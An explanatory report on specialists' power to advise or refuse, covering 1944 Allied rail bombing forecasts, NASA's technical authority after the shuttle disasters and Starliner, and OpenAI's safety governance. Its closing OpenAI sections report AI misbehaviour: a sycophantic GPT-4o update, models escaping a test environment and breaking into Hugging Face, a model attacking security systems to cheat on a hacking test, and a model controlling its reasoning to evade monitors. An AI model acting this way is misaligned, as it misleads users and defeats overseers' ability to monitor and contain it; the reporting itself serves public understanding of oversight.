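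General Dwight Eisenhower became supreme commander for the invasion of France, with Tedder as his deputy, and Zuckerman adapted the method for them. He expected the whole rail network to deteriorate if the Allies spent about 90 days wrecking the places that serviced trains. The Germans would then struggle to bring reinforcements to Normandy and to repair the tracks and bridges that aircraft cut later.

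The planners began with 33 centres and eventually listed 101. According to *Plan for OVERLORD*, a chapter of the American official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, a study of February 1944 estimated that four 500-pound bombs an acre would wreck a centre, and that few centres covered as much as 500 acres. At that rate, a 500-acre centre would need about 450 tons. The study estimated that the whole campaign would take 45,000 of the 108,000 tons that the bombers could drop before the landing.

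A crucial question was how much of the railways' capacity the German forces used. If they gave military trains priority, the Allies would have to destroy all the capacity those trains did not need before military traffic fell at all.

| Estimate | Share used by German military traffic | Capacity to destroy before that traffic suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Air planners, February 1944 | two-thirds | one-third |
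| Railway experts at the US embassy, February 1944 | one-fifth | four-fifths |
| Conclusion after the war | one-third | two-thirds |

The railway experts thought the Allies would have to demolish some 500 railway centres. They and many others preferred to cut bridges and lines around Normandy shortly before the landing. Air Chief Marshal Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the air forces assigned to the invasion, feared that this plan would depend too heavily on good weather. He explained in his despatch in The Gazette that it would also have needed the bombers when other demands on them were greatest, and that the Germans could have sent trains through any gap the attacks left.

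### Oil or railways

General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American heavy bombers in Europe, proposed on 5 March that they attack Germany's oil supply instead. Fourteen plants made 80 per cent of its synthetic petroleum. Spaatz estimated that his plan could halve German petrol supplies within six months. He also argued that German fighters would defend the oil plants, where the Allies could shoot them down, but would not defend railway yards.

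Tedder's case against oil was mainly about timing, since the invasion was less than three months away and the Germans had fuel in stock. At a meeting of the air commanders on 25 March, Spaatz conceded that attacks on oil would have little immediate effect (Dodd and Knapp, 2008, *How Many Frenchmen Did You Kill?*). Eisenhower chose the railways the next day, but left room for an early start on oil and for attacks on bridges and lines near D-Day.

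Harris had objected that his crews could not bomb railway yards accurately enough. To test this, Portal had authorised trial raids on Trappes and Le Mans early in March. They went much better than Harris had predicted, and he gave the plan qualified support at the meeting. The argument over whether to bomb oil or railways was harder to settle by experiment, because both sides were using the same intelligence and drew different lessons from Sicily and Italy.

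### The forecast of French deaths

Portal and General Hastings Ismay, Churchill's chief military assistant, warned Churchill that the raids might cause 80,000 to 160,000 civilian casualties. They expected a quarter of these, 20,000 to 40,000 people, to die. *Bombing France* (Foucrier, 2020) traces the forecast to Cherwell, who opposed the plan and had earlier overestimated what bombing would do to German cities.

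Zuckerman had not expected the controversy. He wrote in his memoirs that by that stage of the war he had become "inured to the idea of casualties". He checked Cherwell's figures and reduced them to between 8,000 and 16,000 victims. Dodd and Knapp explain that the earlier forecasts had exaggerated the weight of bombs the plan would need.

Churchill doubted that the plan justified "slaughtering" French civilians, and feared an "unhealable breach" between France and its allies. Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, thought the French might forgive deaths in the heat of battle, but not deaths caused by a calculated plan. He worried that Europeans would say the Russians were defeating German armies while the British and Americans killed French women and children. Most of the politicians on the Defence Committee agreed with Churchill, and Sir Alan Brooke, the head of the Army, initially agreed too.

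The raids had begun in March, while ministers were still arguing. By 26 April the bombers had hit 32 of the 79 centres then on the list. Brooke had switched sides a week earlier because he did not want to change plans barely six weeks before the landing. At the Defence Committee on 3 May, Tedder put the deaths so far at 3,000 to 4,000 and said the total might stay below Churchill's proposed limit of 10,000. His projection was reasonable, since about two-fifths of the work was done and the same rate would have given a total of 7,500 to 10,000. Tedder also agreed to leave out places where he expected more than 100 deaths.

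Eisenhower told the War Cabinet in a letter of 2 May that the success of D-Day depended on the plan. Tedder, the plan's leading advocate, had drafted the letter. Churchill, still unconvinced, appealed to President Roosevelt on 7 May. Roosevelt replied four days later that he was "not prepared to impose from this distance any restrictions" on the responsible commanders. Eisenhower's decision therefore stood. Churchill could perhaps have held back the British bombers, but only by breaking the agreement that had put them under Eisenhower's direction in April.

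Eisenhower also consulted General Pierre Koenig, commander of the French forces in Britain, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *The 'Transportation Plan'*. TracesOfWar's *Transportation Plan* reports that Koenig replied that the French would accept twice the predicted losses to be rid of the Germans. Koenig's answer mattered politically, but he could not consult the families who lived beside the railway yards.

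### What the raids did

The Allies dropped 63,635 tons of bombs on railway targets between 3 March and 5 June, about 40 per cent more than the February estimate. The bombing exceeded the limit of 100 deaths. Raids on Juvisy, Noisy-le-Sec and Rouen killed about 1,500 people in one night in April, and an American raid on Marseille on 27 May killed 1,752.

Dodd and Knapp think the plan probably did not kill many more than 10,000 people. The accounts of separate raids they rely on add up to just under 11,000 deaths but leave out targets south of Lyon and Saint-Étienne. Adding Marseille alone raises the total to about 12,700, within Foucrier's range of 12,000 to 15,000. Foucrier also gives a figure of 20,000 seriously injured. Allied bombing killed about 57,000 French civilians in the whole war, according to *French children under the Allied bombs, 1940-45* (Dodd, 2016).

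Zuckerman's forecast was therefore very good if his "victims" were deaths, as Foucrier treats them when comparing the figure with Churchill's limit. If they included the injured, the true number was two to four times his estimate, and his error was about as large as Cherwell's, but in the opposite direction. A 1944 paper in the Zuckerman Archive, *Casualties among French civilians resulting from rail centre attacks*, used French civil defence records to compare the results with the estimates. It put the casualties at 46 per cent of the number expected, partly because people had left the threatened districts.

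The effect on German movement is harder to measure. Zuckerman studied French railway records after the liberation of Paris, and his team found German traffic charts in Brussels. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that the raids had "utterly disrupted" German military traffic by the time of the landings. He was judging his own plan, but the charts were good evidence because the Germans had made them for their own use. Foucrier reports that French army scientists also found a fall in rail traffic, of half by early June and three-quarters by early July.

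If the German army's trains needed only a third of the capacity, a fall of half would not by itself have stopped them. Dodd and Knapp report that by late May almost all rail traffic across northern France was German military supplies. This suggests that French civilians lost their trains first, as a French agent had predicted. German troops still had to leave their trains around Paris or as far east as Metz, and Allied aircraft then kept them off the roads in Normandy during the day.

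Zuckerman's raids were only one cause of these delays. Aircraft also attacked the Seine bridges shortly before the landing, and smaller bombers kept striking the railways after it, often achieving more per bomb. Foucrier points out that the railways were already badly run down after four years of occupation, and that the Germans moved some supplies by barge on the Seine. An Allied deception also persuaded Hitler to keep some of his best troops near Calais until late July in case of a second landing. Zuckerman's plan almost certainly slowed the Germans, but these other causes make Eisenhower's claim that D-Day depended on it look too strong.

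### The scientist's part of the choice

Scientists could reasonably expect to settle how accurately crews bombed, how many bombs would wreck a repair shop, how much of the railway the Germans needed and roughly how many people would die. They estimated bombing accuracy well but disagreed badly about how much of the railway the Germans needed. The number of deaths also depended on choices outside the scientists' control, such as which towns the commanders attacked and whether people had time to leave.

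Suppose, for illustration, that a failed landing would have prolonged the war and led to 200,000 more deaths. If the plan killed 10,000 civilians, it would have saved lives overall only if it reduced the chance of failure by more than five percentage points. If it killed 40,000, the reduction would have had to exceed 20 points. Zuckerman's correction could therefore have changed the right decision. But nobody could calculate how much the plan reduced the chance of failure, and Eisenhower had to judge that himself.

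The sum also counts a French civilian killed at home the same as a soldier killed on a beach, and it leaves out how the French might feel about Britain afterwards. Eisenhower was responsible for the landing and gave it the most weight. Churchill and Eden had to think about relations with France after the war. Zuckerman had no special knowledge that could settle this disagreement, and being used to casualties did not qualify him to decide how many the French should bear. His proper role was to give the decision-makers a better estimate of the deaths, which he did only after Cherwell's figures had alarmed them.

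Churchill's objections led to a new forecast, a limit on total deaths and a rule for choosing targets, but they did not stop the plan. He also kept asking Tedder for the death toll, which he called the score. On 23 May Tedder reported 6,062 deaths, based on German and Vichy figures that he thought were probably too high, and a "credit balance" of 3,938. A week later the count from the same sources was 10,776, which was over the limit, but the raids continued.

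On 10 July, Churchill asked Tedder how many Frenchmen he had killed. Tedder's estimate had by then fallen back below 10,000, and he replied that deaths in Caen and elsewhere might "dwarf" the railway plan's total. Dodd and Knapp found that Churchill did not pursue the matter. Eisenhower's headquarters now decided on raids that would once have needed the Cabinet's approval. In September, Bomber Command killed more than 1,500 civilians in Le Havre with little effect on the German defences, and the Cabinet received the news as a routine report.

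## Spaceflight: engineers given power to refuse a launch

A wartime commander could reject his scientists' advice without anyone above him learning that they had given it. Engineers' warnings at NASA could similarly fail to reach senior managers. After losing space shuttles in 1986 and 2003, NASA began requiring some of its engineers and safety officers to approve a launch before it could go ahead. Some people now want AI companies to adopt a similar arrangement.

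### The night before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built them in segments, with rubber O-rings in the joints to stop burning gas from escaping. NASA planned to launch the shuttle Challenger from Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986, and forecasters expected a freezing night before it. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that it should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius).

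They chose that limit because it was the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier launch, a year before, when more hot gas had leaked past the seals than on any other flight. When a booster ignites, the pressure opens the joint slightly, and the squeezed rings have to spring back to fill the gap. The engineers also had results from laboratory tests in which a ring at 100 degrees kept contact with the metal, one at 75 degrees lost it for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50 degrees had still not regained it after ten minutes. They expected the rings on Challenger to be at about 29 degrees.

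No shuttle had flown with rings that cold, so the engineers could not say how likely a failure was. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75 degrees, and NASA's managers took this to mean that the link with cold was unproven. But everyone was comparing flights on which the seals had suffered damage, and leaving out the flights on which they had not. The presidential inquiry into the accident put the two groups together. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, heat had damaged seals on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, and on all four of the flights at 63 degrees or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

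(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. Blackett's sections had made counts like this routinely, but nobody made one that night.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy complained that the company was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether it expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's people then left the line to talk among themselves for about half an hour. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launching, with no engineer voting.

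Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. The seals in a joint of the right-hand booster had failed.

Hardy's remark means that Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. But that power belonged to managers whose company depended on NASA's business, and the Commission concluded that they had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The engineers who understood the seals could not refuse the launch themselves and had no recognised way to reach anyone above the managers on the call.

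The Rogers Commission found that the officials who gave the final approval had not heard of the advice about 53 degrees, or of the engineers' continuing opposition after their managers gave way. It thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. They also did not understand that Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, thought ice on the launch pad made the launch unsafe. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, recounts that Thiokol's engineers had been discussing the trouble with the joints for years, and that the Commission blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol for not informing senior shuttle officials.

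### What the Columbia inquiry found

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing taken in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue them. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and its crew of seven died. The inquiry found that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal after Challenger.

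NASA had strengthened its safety organisation after 1986, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find it vigorous. Instead, the Board found that safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not carry out their own detailed analyses. In meetings, they almost always had less information than the programme did. The Board thought that cost and schedule pressure could easily, if unintentionally, influence the safety staff's judgement.

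The programme could also exempt itself from its own requirements. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and the programme had granted formal exemptions, called waivers, for 3,233 of them. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," Warwick reported.

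The Board recommended an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards and would alone be able to grant waivers. It would also analyse hazards, decide "what is and is not an anomalous event", and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch, according to the recommendations published by Spaceflight Now. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly. NASA's history of the accident quotes the Board's condition that the authority have no responsibility for "schedule or program cost".

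The power to decide what counts as an anomaly could have mattered more than the power to refuse a launch on the day. Foam had come off the tank on many earlier flights, and the programme had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem, so there was no new warning to act on when Columbia was on the pad.

### How a refusal works

NASA adapted the Board's design by spreading technical authority through the whole agency instead of creating one central body for the shuttle. An interim directive from NASA (2024) describes the separation of two lines of authority as the cornerstone of the system. One line contains the programmes, which have budgets and launch dates, and the other contains engineering, safety and medical staff, along with the directors of NASA's centres.

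There are three kinds of technical authority, whose most senior holders are the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. Others hold delegated authority at the centres and in individual programmes. A programme's chief engineer, for instance, works beside the programme manager every day but gets his authority from the centre's director of engineering. According to NASA (2013), programmes do not fund the technical authorities, who sit on the boards that approve changes and must agree to any waiver of the requirements they own. The agency's name for the principle that "projects don't check their own work" is its golden rule.

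Suppose a programme wants to fly a valve that has not passed a test required by the engineering authority. The programme manager cannot waive the test. If the chief engineer also refuses to waive it, the manager must comply, but NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explain that he may ask for a review at a higher level. The disagreement then goes up the programme and engineering lines of management together, one level at a time, until the two people at the same level agree or it reaches the administrator, who runs NASA and can decide either way. An engineer without formal authority can also start such an appeal by asking higher managers to review his objection and put it on record, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*.

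Under *NPR 7120.5F*, NASA's rules for spaceflight programmes, when a danger cannot be removed, the technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people exposed to it (or someone speaking for them) must consent, and the manager must formally accept it. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can agree after all, disagree but support the decision, or lodge a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on and the points in dispute, and send them up together. A manager may go ahead while an appeal is pending if he tells the next level up. This is tolerable for a design change, but it would make an appeal against a launch pointless. The rules ask for the appeal to be decided before the manager acts whenever possible.

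The administrator's power to override meets the wartime argument from responsibility, but he has to use it knowing that a specialist has refused.

### Two votes against Discovery

NASA was still building this system when two of its most senior specialists opposed a launch. In June 2006 it held a readiness review for Discovery's STS-121 mission, the second shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia. Engineers had removed a large foam ramp from the fuel tank because it had shed a one-pound piece the previous July. They had not redesigned the smaller ice-frost ramps, which were foam covers over metal brackets on the tank.

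Engineers at Marshall predicted that these ramps would shed foam four times during the launch. NASA rated the risk from the ramps "probable/catastrophic", according to a document quoted in NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). According to Kestenbaum (2006), about 20 senior officials voted at the end of the review, and chief engineer Chris Scolese and head of safety Bryan O'Connor voted no-go. Both declined to agree to the launch when they signed the certificate of flight readiness.

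Michael Griffin, the NASA administrator, cleared Discovery to fly anyway. Harwood (2006) reported in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* that Griffin did not accept the rating of probable and catastrophic. He also faced a government deadline of 2010 to finish the International Space Station and retire the shuttle. Griffin said NASA would have to take "some programmatic risks" to meet it (Spaceflight Now). He acknowledged the danger, telling reporters before the launch, "We are playing the odds" (quoted in *NASA Chief*).

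O'Connor and Scolese did not press the matter further. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they said they wanted the ramps redesigned before the flight but believed the crew could return safely. If foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could wait on the space station for rescue. The two men therefore saw a danger to the vehicle and not directly to the crew. O'Connor also told reporters he had voted no-go partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Once Griffin had heard them and decided, they had nobody higher in the agency to appeal to.

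Their argument about the crew had a weakness, because the rescue plan relied on launching a second shuttle whose tank had the same kind of ramps. If foam had crippled Discovery, NASA would have had to expose a rescue crew to the same hazard, though the astronauts could probably have waited on the station while engineers looked for a remedy.

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later. The landing does not show that Griffin was right, because even if the ramps had given Discovery a one in 20 chance of destruction, it would still have landed safely 19 times out of 20. But we can judge how he reached the decision. In 1986 the final decision-maker did not know that engineers had objected, but in 2006 Griffin heard the objections directly from the people making them. They put their refusal on a certificate, and the public knew before the launch that he had overruled them.

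But O'Connor and Scolese were among the most powerful specialists in NASA, and they had the attention of the press. Their case is weak evidence of whether an engineer several levels below them would have refused, or of what would have happened to him if he had.

### Starliner

Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing, gave the system a harder test. NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station through its commercial crew programme. On 5 June 2024 Starliner launched on its first crewed flight, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams for a planned stay of about eight days. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. For a time it could not move forward, and it docked only after controllers recovered four of the thrusters. NASA and Boeing then argued for most of the summer about whether Wilmore and Williams should return in it.

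NASA's leaders knew what had gone wrong before Challenger and Columbia. Russ DeLoach, the head of safety, said during the dispute that he was very focused on "combating organizational silence", The Space Review reported. When reporters asked about rumours of formal dissents, officials replied that there was nothing to dissent from yet because no position had been agreed.

That answer was correct under the rules, but the rules have a gap. An engineer can formally dissent only from a decision. Until managers announce one, even if they appear to have already made it, an engineer who disagrees can only try to persuade them, as an adviser would.

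In February 2026 NASA published a 312-page investigation that drew on 66 interviews about how the agency and Boeing had made their decisions. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reprints a passage about dissent. The investigators found that leaders of the commercial crew programme and Boeing had seemed ready early on to accept the risk of flying the astronauts home. Technical authorities, and people from the space station programme and flight operations, felt their input was "undervalued or ignored". One person recalled others asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Only an intervention from outside the programme's usual process got more data analysed before the final decision.

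According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, people told the investigators about yelling in the meetings, which one called "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Some felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Engineers had made the same complaint after both shuttle accidents, and it persisted despite independent pay and the right to refuse.

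NASA nevertheless decided in August to bring Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving no spare for one direction of control. The investigators wrote that losing the remaining thruster for that direction would have killed a crew. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress, had observed the meetings and commended the decision.

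It is hard to know how much credit the technical authorities deserve for this. They were on the side that prevailed, and managers could not leave them out of the decision the way Thiokol's managers had left out their engineers. But the station programme and flight operations had similar doubts, and NASA had another spacecraft that could bring the crew home. Griffin would have had to give up much more to say no in 2006. Some interviewees thought that managers who had worked on the shuttle were used to having no such alternative and assumed that accepting the risk was the only realistic option.

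### What a signature could not supply

The power to refuse did less to protect the crew before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight in 2019 had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk without settling that question. The investigators concluded that this had mischaracterised how serious the danger was. A technical authority who relies on a mistaken description of a risk may sign in good faith, and the signature then makes the risk look better understood than it is.

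Part of the problem was that NASA did not have enough data and knowledge about the spacecraft, because it was buying a service from Boeing instead of directing the design. The investigators named this "hands-off approach" as a root cause. Requiring engineers' signatures did not make up for the missing information. Engineers could in principle have withheld approval until Boeing supplied more. But for 41 months of the five years before the flight, the launch was officially no more than six months away, so anyone who asked for a long new series of tests would usually have seemed to be holding up an imminent launch.

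After the thrusters failed, NASA did not formally declare a mishap or a close call. Declaring one would have started a known procedure. The safety panel found that the lack of a declaration left staff confused about who had authority to decide and who owned the risk, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The panel recommended that NASA change its rules on declaring mishaps. The team managing the mission published no agendas for its meetings, so people felt they had to attend all of them in case the decision about the crew was made there. Jared Isaacman, who became administrator after the flight, said that leadership had failed at several levels, up to and including the administrator at the time, and that he could not imagine why top leaders had not been directly involved.

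In 2006 O'Connor used his vote to bring the decision to Griffin. For much of the summer of 2024, a named person could overrule a refusal, but no vote had yet required him to consider one.

Isaacman reorganised NASA in May 2026. The associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, also became chief engineer, and the directorates that run the agency's missions began reporting directly to Isaacman. In a letter to staff, Isaacman argued that taking the associate administrator out of the line of command over missions would let him advise with "maximum objectivity", in keeping with the Columbia inquiry (*A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, 2026). Isaacman also gave Kshatriya 60 days to recommend how to strengthen the technical authorities while keeping them independent, and asked him to consider adding one for operations.

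The change gives the chief engineer a higher rank, which should make him harder to ignore. It also removes a level of management between the missions and the administrator, who hears the final appeal. When an engineer's refusal reaches Isaacman, he will have to decide between the chief engineer and a programme that now reports directly to the administrator, with launch dates he has promised to meet. Griffin faced the same conflict in 2006, when he also had a deadline. The Columbia inquiry had wanted the people responsible for technical standards to have nothing to do with the schedule. NASA could separate the engineers who refuse a launch from the schedule, but it could not do this for the administrator who can overrule them.

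## OpenAI: testers overruled in 2025, a model shelved in 2026

At OpenAI, the staff who assess a new model's dangers can only advise. A committee of part-time directors has the power to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. At NASA, by contrast, some engineers can refuse to approve a launch, although the administrator can overrule them.

### Advisers who cannot filibuster

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development. The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed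 or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Before a release, staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The recommendation goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

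As in the wartime arrangement, the group advises and leadership decides, but these advisers have less protection. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. A member who annoys Altman can lose the seat at the end of the year, whereas Dickins had a civil service career to fall back on if he annoyed Harris. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its advice.

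The group settles a few questions itself. It approves the company's analyses of how a model might cause severe harm and rules on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. But Altman or his delegate can change the framework after hearing the group's recommendation. In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that violating this second document can bring penalties under Californian law. It also found that the document omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. The group's role therefore depends mainly on a company policy.

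That policy is overdue for revision. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, and announced a rewrite in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November 2026 do not include a new version.

### The committee's veto

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions for not objecting. The agreement with California is the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October.

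Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. This power is a veto because Altman cannot override the committee on his own.

The committee might need this power if a model were dangerous in a way the Preparedness Framework does not cover, or if the tests missed something. The thresholds can also become easier to meet. OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. A model could then meet OpenAI's requirements even though the company would have held it back a month earlier.

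OpenAI agreed in the memorandum that the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, so on paper the agreement confirmed an existing power. It also made the power harder to remove quietly, because the nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to it, though the clause does not require his consent.

OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests. Griffin, by contrast, had to weigh a deadline against his engineers' doubts about Discovery.

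In practice, nearly the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain counted ten directors of the nonprofit, and all but one, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Kolter is the computer scientist who chairs the committee. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, did not serve on the company's board. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to the nonprofit's board. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar interviewed for the article, thought the arrangement better than earlier proposals but said of directors who serve on both boards that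 "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The committee has used its power to delay models. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, found no public details of when or why the committee intervened. So it is not known whether either model had already met the company's thresholds, the situation the memorandum specifically provides for.

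The delays caused by requests for information may be the more significant part of Kolter's evidence. Coastal Command could develop its 600-pound bomb without the scientists because nobody needed their agreement. OpenAI's managers need the committee's approval, so when it asks for more data, they have a reason to supply it and wait. This supports the view that specialists who can refuse a launch will see more information than advisers do.

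But the committee can ask only about what it knows or suspects. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The chair of both boards, Bret Taylor, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Columbia inquiry found that NASA's safety staff almost always knew less than the shuttle programme did. Directors with a veto but no staff of their own could easily be in the same position.

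### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The company explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

The update combined several changes to the model's training. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI later concluded that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

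Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation that could have checked whether they were right.

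OpenAI chose the measured results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It used "we" throughout its account and did not name the person who decided.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

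At Coastal Command, photographs of attacks had corrected the crews' impressions of their own aim. OpenAI's measurements could not provide the same correction for the update, because the company had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested it by asking whether users approved. Both a flattering model and a better one would do well on such a test.

Some invented figures show how much attention the testers deserved. Imagine that one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and that testers complain about 70 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. After a complaint, the chance that the update is faulty rises from 10 per cent to

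(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28

or 28 per cent. If users like flattering updates as much as sound ones, a favourable A/B test leaves this figure unchanged. A 28 per cent chance of a fault might not be enough to abandon an update, but it would easily justify another week of testing.

The Preparedness Framework probably gave the testers no routine way to take their worries to the Safety Advisory Group. Flattery does not meet its definition of severe harm, and nine days before the release OpenAI had removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks. The framework also covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability or could otherwise take a model past one of the thresholds.

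OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. The promise covered how the people in charge would weigh such concerns, but it gave no tester the right to refuse a release. Testers remained advisers, though with a stronger claim to be heard.

### The training pause of August 2026

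More than a year later, OpenAI stopped some of its work before a model reached the public. Voss (2026) reported in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that the company paused its largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) in August, after cybersecurity researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". Voss added that some business customers lost access mid-task without warning.

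OpenAI's own posts confirm the pause but give a different order of events. The company had already disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed the attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that lacked stronger security controls |
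| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with the largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Voss's account of the pause omits the incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week pause followed the incident, and the restart came before the company announced its final rating. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI made the preliminary assessment itself, based on its evaluations and expert opinion.

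The claim about customers is doubtful. Astra was not yet on general release in August, and the posts describe pauses in training and internal research without mentioning customers. *Path to Astra* warns that some tasks on the company's API would stop if a monitor detected a possible violation. The claim may have come from this warning, but the warning concerned safeguards for the coming release.

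The pause set the company back, but its leaders also controlled how it ended. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI instead improvised the safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI kept some smaller-scale training going under stricter controls, then judged that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. They may well have been, but nobody outside the company could compare them with a standard written beforehand. The shuttle programme's thousands of waivers show how easily an organisation can excuse itself from its own rules.

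Some evidence supported releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI built a test in which a model faced a very hard hacking task and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to try. OpenAI disclosed this problem and added other safeguards, then released the model without solving it.

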